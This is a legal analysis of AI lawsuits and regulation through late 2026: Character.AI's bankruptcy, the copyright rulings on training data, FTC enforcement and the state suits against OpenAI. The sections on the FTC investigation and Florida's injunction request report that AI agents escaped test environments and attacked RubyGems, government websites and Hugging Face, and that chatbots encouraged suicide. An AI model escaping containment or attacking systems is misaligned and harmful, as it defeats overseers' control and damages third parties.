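Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, owing more than $50 million. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that its high costs, together with potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to support the business. The lawsuits were therefore one cause among several, and the company's high costs might have bankrupted it without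 them.

Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company, and people seeking damages must seek payment alongside its other creditors. State officials can usually continue to enforce consumer-protection law. Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company and its founders in January 2026. Pennsylvania had brought its licensing case over chatbot doctors in May, and the company pointed to disclaimers that its characters were fictional. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* attributes the Pennsylvania case to the state's attorney general, but a filing by the states attributes it to Pennsylvania's medical board.

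Forty attorneys general made that filing on October 14. It was a notice to the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with the company's safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes what they wanted from a buyer, which included:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- limits on open-ended chats with minors
- removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
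- safeguards for users in crisis
- no training on users' chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

The states were particularly worried about weaknesses in the ban on open-ended chat for minors. They said it worked only when the company correctly identified a user as a minor, users could get around it, and it did not cover a feature called Stories. It was also voluntary, so a buyer could drop it. The states had tried to negotiate binding terms with the company before the bankruptcy but reached no agreement. A settlement signed in time could have required any later owner to keep the safeguards.

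The states initially got little of what they wanted from the sale process. The judge indicated on October 30 that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules. A draft contract for buyers of the app then omitted all nine of the states' conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In mid-November, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million for the app and its user data. Its promises about users' privacy would have ended when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

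On November 23, forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists their complaints. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could have resold the data. The contract also did not reveal who was behind the bidder, Smirks and Pangs. The judge accepted it as the lead bidder only after it disclosed its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. At the states' urging, he also ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who examines how a sale would affect users.

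Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the new owner will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets one of the states' main demands, although their pressure may not have been the only reason for it. Excluding minors depends on Character.AI knowing which users they are, and the states believe it misclassified many of them as adults between 2022 and 2025.

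Smirks and Pangs also says it is committed to high safety and privacy standards, but this commitment will bind it only if it becomes part of the contract or the court's order. The judge has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026, and could still add conditions then.

### Copyright and training data

Copyright plaintiffs have had an easier task than the families. They have to show only that a company copied their work without permission or a legal excuse, while the families have to show what drove a person to suicide. Copyright plaintiffs can also claim damages for each work, within a range set by law, without proving a financial loss. When a company downloads hundreds of thousands of books in the same way, the copyright owners can sue together as a class, whereas each death needs its own evidence.

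The developers' main defense is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Training a language model usually involves copying entire books for commercial gain, which counts against the developer. Developers reply that the model learns patterns of language from the books and does not replace reading them.

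Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on that argument in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately and found that training Claude was highly transformative and a fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had merely replaced its paper copies with digital ones. But building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, even if Anthropic used some of them for training.

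Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, because they had presented too little evidence that Meta's models damaged the market for their books. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful, and said that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges disagreed most about competition. Alsup compared the authors' worry about a flood of new books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more rivals. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He thought this market dilution could defeat a fair-use defence even if the model never reproduced an author's sentences. The theory could help writers of romance novels or how-to guides more than famous novelists,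 whose readers are less likely to accept a substitute.

The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup treated acquiring a pirated library as a separate act that later training could not excuse. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, so the pirated source did not defeat Meta's defence. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. A developer would therefore prefer Alsup's view of training and Chhabria's view of downloading.

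Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. He allowed the authors to represent a class covering roughly 482,000 books. Damages could have ranged from about $360 million, at the minimum of $750 per book, to more than $70 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

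The settlement covers past conduct but not claims over what Claude writes. It does not license future training or require Anthropic to delete any models. The price is specific to this class, which excluded books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time. Divided among all seven million downloaded copies, the payment is about $214 each. By settling, Anthropic also avoided an appeal over the pirated library, which might have produced a binding rule.

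A binding ruling came instead from a case about a much simpler system. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, including its editors' summaries of points in court decisions. On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS had built a direct competitor to Westlaw. The judges distinguished its tool from generative AI, so they left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

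The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners can sue them in its federal court. ROSS had already closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

These cases give developers a rough ranking of ways to acquire training data. A licence from the copyright owner is safest. One trial judge has supported buying printed books and scanning them. Downloading from pirate sites is the most dangerous, because even a developer whose training is lawful may owe damages for the library it kept. Using a company's material to build a rival to its product is also risky, especially in the Third Circuit. Developers also have reason to record where each work came from, since a company that cannot separate purchased copies from pirated ones will find it harder to limit its liability.

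No appeals court appears to have decided whether training a generative model on lawfully acquired books is fair use, or whether Chhabria's theory of market dilution is correct. Neither California judge had to decide how copyright law applies when a chatbot reproduces substantial parts of a protected work for its users. That question is part of the combined suits that authors and news publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, reported that those suits were still pending in November 2026.

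## The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a consumer-protection law, across the whole country, which neither a local prosecutor nor a private plaintiff can do. Section 5 doesn't mention AI, so the agency has to argue that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. Most of its AI cases accuse a company of exaggerating what its product could do or of misleading people about their data. It has also sued a retailer for using AI carelessly. In its most disputed case, it held a company responsible for what customers might do with its writing tool, but later commissioners set aside the order about a year after it became final.

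### Why the FTC prefers cases to rules

The FTC has political as well as procedural reasons to avoid writing general rules. In 1978 it proposed limiting advertisements for sugary foods during children's television programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan, saying it would make the agency "a great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

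The FTC can still make rules when a problem is old and well documented. In August 2024 all five commissioners approved a rule against fake reviews, including those written by AI, less than two years after the agency first asked for public comment. The agency could cite years of earlier cases to show that fake reviews were common.

The FTC's cases are also limited in how much money they can obtain. The agency cannot fine most first offenders, and in 2021 a Supreme Court ruling removed its quickest route to refunds for consumers. It now gets large sums mainly from companies that also broke one of its existing rules, such as those on telemarketing and on selling business opportunities. This helps explain why its biggest AI judgments are against people selling money-making schemes rather than AI developers.

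### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of past shoplifting. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of suspects and alerted employees to matches, many of which were wrong. In one five-day period, it sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 stores for a single person's picture. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of others or called the police. According to the FTC (2023), the system was particularly likely to wrongly flag women and people of colour.

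The FTC sued in December 2023, calling this an unfair practice. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had filled the database with poor-quality images, had barely trained its staff and had not kept track of false matches. Shoppers could not reasonably avoid the harm because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system. The agency did not argue that facial recognition is unlawful in itself. It had described its approach to such technology in a nonbinding policy statement that May, and Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) treats the case as a sign of what could happen to companies that ignored the statement.

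Rite Aid settled the same day. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to set up a monitoring programme if it wanted to use such systems for certain purposes afterwards. The FTC also accused it of breaking an earlier settlement with the agency.

Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the five-year ban. Other retailers can still use the complaint as a checklist of precautions, although no judge decided whether Rite Aid's failures were unfair.

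### Orders to delete models

Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. The FTC had developed this remedy in earlier privacy settlements. In 2021 it settled allegations that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled many users about whether facial recognition was switched on and had used their photos to develop facial-recognition technology. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

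A company that had to delete only the data would keep most of what it had gained, because a trained model no longer needs the data. Having to delete the model too takes away that benefit and may hurt the company far more than a fine. The threat of losing a model gives developers a reason to check where their data came from before they start training.

Applying the remedy to a frontier model would be much harder. The Everalbum order covered any model the company had developed even partly from users' facial data. Read literally, a similar order against a chatbot developer could require it to destroy a very expensive model because of a tiny fraction of its training data. Developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model, so a narrower deletion may not be possible. A court would probably hesitate to order the destruction of the whole model, and the company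 would have strong reasons to fight such an order. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic required the company to destroy pirated files but not its models.

### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three involved supposed business opportunities, which FTC staff described as an old type of scheme, according to the law firm Reed Smith. One defendant, FBA Machine, allegedly guaranteed customers substantial income from online shops run with AI software and took more than $15 million from them. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the company later agreed to a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, which it and its owner could not afford to pay in full.

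A fourth case concerned DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

These four cases applied ordinary advertising law to companies that mentioned AI, and all five commissioners supported them. The commissioners split 3–2 over the fifth defendant, a small company called Rytr.

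### Rytr

Rytr sells a generative AI writing tool. One of its options produced detailed, convincing customer reviews from very little input. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the option's likely only use was to help people post fake ones.

The agency accused Rytr of giving others the means to mislead the public, rather than of deceiving its own customers. An older theory, known as "means and instrumentalities", treats this as a violation of Section 5. The agency also alleged that it was unfair to offer a tool that could produce so many reviews without regard for accuracy.

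Rytr settled without admitting liability. It agreed not to offer any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews or testimonials, but it could keep selling its general writing tool. The three Democratic commissioners gave the order final approval on December 16, 2024, five weeks before President Trump took office. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

Ferguson argued that the theory would also condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or smartphones, since people could use them to create false advertisements. He wrote that treating an AI tool as illegal because of possible fraud could turn honest innovators into lawbreakers. He and Holyoak also objected that the FTC had not shown that Rytr knew of any fraud, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

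A year later Ferguson could act on his dissent. Trump had made him chairman and dismissed the two remaining Democrats, and the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, another Republican, set the Rytr order aside. They were then the only members of the five-seat commission, Broadband Breakfast reported. According to Inside Privacy, this was the first time the agency had acted on the plan's instruction about past orders. The law firm Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), called the move unusual.

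Ferguson and Meador did not reject the idea that a supplier can be liable. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they recognised at least three situations in which it can:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

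They found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. Rytr had not written any marketing material itself, and the complaint acknowledged that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. High volumes did not prove that Rytr knew of any deception. They wrote that the unfairness claim also failed because the complaint neither showed a likely injury to consumers nor properly weighed it against the tool's benefits. In their view, the order only burdened innovation and protected nobody, because it corrected no violation.

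Their best argument is that the FTC showed no evidence that anyone posted a fake review. The agency had investigated Rytr and had some of its usage records, so it should have been able to trace at least a few reviews to a shopping site. Because it didn't, it was asking people to infer the harm from the product's design.

The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because Rytr's tool could invent details of an experience the user never had. The order also removed only Rytr's option for generating reviews. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate tens of thousands of them. Because those numbers were in Rytr's own records, a court might have decided that the company had reason to know what was happening. But the ban also stopped people who wanted help describing something they had really bought. Limiting the number of reviews, or requiring users to supply the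 facts, would have dealt with most of the abuse while burdening those users less.

No court is likely to decide who was right about Rytr. The company consented to both the order and its later removal, so nobody had a reason to appeal. Its consent to the removal also let the commissioners skip the usual notice and thirty days for the company to answer.

FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, but this one lasted a year and six days. The other Operation AI Comply cases fared better, and Ferguson and Meador cited the DoNotPay order as an example of proper enforcement. The obvious difference is that commissioners from both parties had accepted the legal theory in those cases. The commissioners' votes and any dissent can therefore help a company judge how seriously to take a competitor's settlement. One reversal is not much evidence, but it is consistent with commissioners leaving alone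 the cases they would have brought themselves.

The legal form of a settlement also affects how easily new commissioners can undo it. They could cancel the Rytr order by themselves because the FTC had issued it. The Rite Aid settlement was a federal court order, so they would have had to ask a judge. The 2024 rule on fake reviews would be even harder to remove, because the FTC would have to repeat the public rulemaking process. That rule still bans businesses from posting fake reviews, so some of the conduct that worried the FTC in *Rytr* remains illegal.

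A future commission could also bring back the broader theory. The 2025 decision does not bind it, although a defendant would quote that decision in court. Developers of AI tools therefore cannot safely rely on either version of the rule.

### The companion-chatbot inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies tested for harm before and after release, made money from engagement, designed characters, enforced age limits and used what people told the chatbots. All three commissioners then in office voted for the inquiry. Holyoak had pressed for it after reports that employees had warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users.

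These special orders were for a study, so the companies had to answer them but did not have to change anything. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published its findings or announced a case based on them. The delay is not unusual. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report almost four years later. One of the seven chatbot companies, Character Technologies, has already gone bankrupt.

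The inquiry may still have added to the pressure on Character.AI, which announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors a month later.

### The cases of 2026

The FTC's completed AI cases in 2026 have been limited to deception. In March it settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds. The company and its operators agreed to stop selling business opportunities, and the settlement includes an $18 million judgment, according to DiResta. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that companies advertising AI products had to follow the same truth-in-advertising principles as "everyone else".

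In May the agency settled with Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over a service called Active Listening. The firms allegedly told advertisers that it used AI to pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices, with their consent, and target ads at them. The FTC found that the service did not listen to anyone. The firms were reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup. The orders, which the FTC (2026) made final in August, require the three firms to pay $930,000 in total. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the agency said that the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked. That remark is a warning to anyone planning to build a service that does listen, but the FTC did not have to prove it.

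The FTC goes further in a policy statement it proposed on July 1. It reasons that AI companies advertise their systems as giving the best answers they can, so consumers expect the systems to aim for accuracy. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal may be deceiving them. Honest errors would not count as deception, and a company could protect itself with a clear disclosure, but not one buried in its terms of service. The FTC also warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they alter answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. President Trump had asked in a December 2025 executive order for a statement on such laws.

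Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection matters most for disputed subjects such as immigration or gender, where officials would have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like before they could show that a company had distorted one. The FTC could easily show that a chatbot secretly favours its owner's products. Even if the FTC adopted the proposed statement, it would not bind anyone, and later commissioners could withdraw it. But a company that receives conflicting instructions from Colorado and the FTC may not want to wait for the statement to be withdrawn.

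The agency has since turned to the developers of frontier models. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

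Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and plans to make senior executives testify. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have sued either company.

Section 5 fits such incidents poorly. A deception case would depend on what the companies told customers about safety, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials. An unfairness case could address the cyberattacks directly, but the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the victim of an attack may be a business that never used the developer's products. Ferguson's reasoning in *Rytr* would not help the companies much, because he objected to blaming a supplier for what its customers might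 do. Here the developers were running the models themselves, and the attacks had already happened.

The investigation also shows that the FTC's priorities can change under the same leadership. In December 2025 Ferguson cancelled an order because it burdened AI innovation. By October 2026 he was co-chairing the President's task force on AI, and the FTC was preparing to question the industry's executives under oath.

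## State consumer-protection suits against OpenAI

The FTC is still gathering documents from OpenAI, but states have already taken the company to court. Florida sued in June 2026, eight more states sued on a single day in October, and Oregon sued in November. All of them accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it knew of serious dangers. The FTC has brought deception claims of this kind for decades, but the states want far more than the agency can usually get from a first offender. Oregon is asking for more than $2 billion, and Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

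### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

A gunman carried out a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, accusing it of helping make the attack possible, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have charged the company or any of its employees.

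Florida can punish someone who helps with a crime as if they had committed it, but only if the helper intended the crime to happen. ChatGPT's answers to the gunman would not show that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting. The new law Uthmeier is seeking would be better suited to a company, because it provides for fines and outside monitoring and a company cannot go to prison. But it would not help him with this case, because the Constitution forbids a state from punishing conduct under a criminal law passed afterwards.

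A civil suit requires much less proof of intent. On June 1, 2026, Uthmeier sued OpenAI's main corporate entities and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County, a mostly rural area in central Florida. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state's consumer-protection statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state only has to prove that OpenAI should have known it was treating consumers unfairly or deceptively, not that it intended to mislead anyone.

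Four of the ten counts in Florida's suit use the consumer-protection statute. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida is combining the usual claims of an attorney general with those that families of users who died have brought in California. The state can sue without a bereaved family as plaintiff, and it can seek orders that protect everyone in Florida.

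Florida's deception claim relies on OpenAI's marketing. The company posted that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD experts in the user's pocket. Advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, without mentioning that it makes mistakes. Florida contrasts these claims with a study in which AI chatbots misrepresented the news about 45% of the time.

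The safety claim is the more promising target. The news study covered several companies' chatbots, and an advertisement about a farm doesn't promise accurate answers about world events. OpenAI can also point to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that, after it called the product safe for teenagers, parents should have expected the chatbot to discuss methods of suicide.

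Florida also uses Altman's warnings about AI against him. It argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits, and it includes among those dangers human extinction, which OpenAI's leaders have described as possible. Altman's warnings are weak evidence in a product liability case because they concern much more powerful systems, and a jury would have to judge the chatbot that Floridians were using.

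The claims against Altman personally depend on whether he took part in the conduct. Florida alleges that he chose which features went into ChatGPT and released GPT-4o, the model at issue in many private suits, without enough safety review. A permanent injunction against him as well as the company could still bind him after he left OpenAI.

### The dispute over federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. The company argued that one of the ten counts required a court to decide a question of federal law. In that count, Florida alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and that this was also an unfair practice under Florida law.

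Florida's lawyers had prepared for a move to federal court by stating in the complaint that they were bringing no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to show what public policy required. On July 10 they asked Judge Cannon to send the case back to state court and make OpenAI pay their costs, WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

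The federal court sent the case back to Highlands County in September, in a ruling that focused on the consumer-protection claims (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state claim generally does not become federal merely because it borrows a federal standard. It must depend on a disputed federal question that matters to the federal system as a whole, and such cases are rare. Florida could also win on most of its other counts without mentioning COPPA.

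The choice between state and federal court also affects whether similar suits can be combined. If they are in federal courts around the country, a panel of judges can assign them to one judge for the early stages. Courts in different states have no such procedure. OpenAI lost its first attempt to move a case to federal court a month before eight more states sued it, and those states' lawyers can now use the same disclaimer.

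### Florida's request to control model development

On September 28, two weeks after news of the return to state court, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the judge to order while the case continues:

- OpenAI must not develop new AI models without independent safety guardrails.
- It must keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.
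- It must not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards.
- It must stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy.
- ChatGPT must not talk like a human, for example by using the first person, or prolong conversations to keep people engaged.

Florida judges usually grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, could not be adequately compensated with money, and seeks an order that serves the public interest. The state may be able to prove irreparable harm more easily than a private plaintiff, because courts sometimes presume it when a statute authorises officials to seek an injunction. A judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond, the deposit that would normally cover a defendant's losses if the injunction was wrongly granted.

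The request about children's data is the most conventional, since federal law already requires parental consent. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would go much further. OpenAI could limit the ban to Florida, but it would need a reliable way to identify minors, and teenagers could argue that the state was blocking their access to lawful information. An order against first-person language would directly regulate what the chatbot says. In *Garcia*, the Florida case against Character.AI, the federal judge declined to decide at an early stage whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, so the Highlands County judge has little precedent to follow.

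The request about new models has the weakest connection to the original suit. None of the specific orders Florida requested in June concerned future models, although the state complained about inadequate safety testing. Consumer-protection law covers what companies sell and how they advertise it, and a model in training has no customers. OpenAI also develops its models outside Florida. It can turn off a product for teenagers in one state, but it cannot limit a change in training to that state, so a county judge's order on new models would affect users around the world.

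Uthmeier responds that unreleased systems have already done damage. He cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or tried to break into other organisations' systems, including the coding service RubyGems, US government websites and the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents are much better evidence about model development than anything in ChatGPT's advertisements. But most of the victims were probably not Florida consumers, and the state would still have to explain how its consumer law covers them.

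He also argues that OpenAI has invited such an order. According to Stan, his lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and he said Altman could join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down. This is a good political argument but a poor legal one, because an executive can consistently want the government to slow every developer down and still oppose an order that stops only his own company.

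A judge who granted the request would have to supervise an extremely complicated engineering project. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and a court cannot fairly punish a company for breaking an order it could not understand. The judge would have to decide whether "developing a new model" means the first large training run, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, or a minor update to a model already on sale.

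The judge would then need to decide what the guardrails are and who provides them. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the state as asking for third-party guardrails, which could mean several things. An outside group could test a model for its ability to hack computers, check whether the company's containment works, or watch the agents as they run. Each job requires different access and expertise. Someone would also have to decide which results are bad enough to stop development, and how to protect trade secrets without letting OpenAI hide its failures.

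Judges can appoint an expert or a monitor to help them, and American courts have overseen prisons and school systems this way for years. Those courts could usually compare what they saw with an established legal standard, but no Florida statute defines a safe training run. A more practical order might require OpenAI to report serious incidents to the court and preserve its records. The state's experts could then examine evidence they now know about mostly from the company's own statements and the press.

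As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a response. Even if the court granted the motion in full, Florida would not gain permanent control over OpenAI's models.

### Eight suits on one day

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Four of them announced the suits together at the Iowa Capitol (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). Arizona's attorney general is the only Democrat among the eight.

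Bernard and Hendrix found that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly claim that OpenAI had no basis for telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. They make a parallel claim about its promises that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. They blame the chatbot for encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and for giving dangerous medical advice. They also allege more mundane harms, such as bad tax advice.

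The states allege that several things made OpenAI look safer than it was, including its nonprofit origins, a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep, and ratings that presented its app as suitable for children aged 12 or 13 and over. Some of these examples are much stronger than others because a deceptive claim must be material. Many parents would have looked at the age rating, but few would have chosen a chatbot because of how its maker allocated computing power.

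Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees the suits as a sign that attorneys general will now act quickly against AI developers. They moved faster than they had against social media companies, but fewer states joined. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users "that many other AI products lack". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry instead of one company. That is a fair criticism of these lawsuits. If OpenAI has better protections than its competitors, the states have begun with one of the more careful companies, and an order against it could send teenagers to a less careful one. But the criticism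 does not answer a claim that OpenAI misled parents about its own product.

Florida is using a private firm, Keller Postman, alongside its own staff. It is unclear whether the eight states hired the same firm, or how they are paying any outside lawyers. States often give outside lawyers in such cases a share of whatever they recover, and many cap that share. The arrangement lets a small office take on a company with far greater legal resources, at little risk to taxpayers. It also gives the lawyers a reason to prefer cash to product changes such as better age checks, because their fee comes only from the money recovered. Courts generally accept these contracts as long as government lawyers stay in control of the case.

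The complaints differ in some of their claims. Montana, for example, sues under its privacy law as well. Iowa makes the most unusual addition, a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

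Iowa's count on agents matters most for frontier models in the October suits. The other claims are largely about how a finished chatbot treats its users, and OpenAI could settle many of them by changing that chatbot. If Iowa won on this count, OpenAI might have to change how it tests models before selling them. As in Florida, the difficulty is that the state must connect an experiment inside a company to the people its laws protect. OpenAI could argue that Iowans neither bought the experimental model nor were harmed by it. Iowa could reply that a company that markets itself as careful deceives customers when it runs dangerous tests in secret, but that would make the count another version of the deception claim.

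In May 2026 the same court, the Polk County district court, allowed Bird's consumer-fraud suit against the gaming platform Roblox to proceed, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office *Newsroom*. That ruling does not bind the judge in the OpenAI case, but it suggests that at least one local judge is willing to apply consumer law to an online service used by children.

### Oregon's suit

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI in Multnomah County on November 17. He told OPB that no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit (*Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). He was responding to cases around the country and to a worry that technology was moving faster than consumer protection.

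Oregon sued three months after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so it could attack specific promises about how that product works. It relies on tests by Common Sense Media, a group that assesses media and technology for families. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work, Seeks Over $2 Billion*, describes three problems that the testers found:

- Accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to the teenage protections, even when the tester said outright that they were 13.
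- More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent at first sent that parent no alerts. Accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics did send them.
- The testers tried 201 prompts that called for a crisis or medical resource. ChatGPT offered one 74% of the time and named a crisis hotline 23% of the time, although it suggested talking to a trusted adult in 94% of cases.

These results come from test accounts and don't show how often real teenagers encounter the same failures. A suggestion to talk to an adult may also be more useful to some teenagers than a phone number. Still, the test results are better evidence of deception than a list of tragedies, because a court can compare what OpenAI said a feature did with what it did in a test. The problem with alerts is particularly serious for parents who link an account because their child is already in trouble.

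Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion in damages, separate from any civil penalties. It also wants stronger age checks, clearer warnings, and parental controls that work as OpenAI advertised. Megaw reports that ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in the state, so Oregon is asking for more than $2,000 per user. Rayfield will have to show losses on that scale, which will be difficult with incidents that mostly happened outside Oregon.

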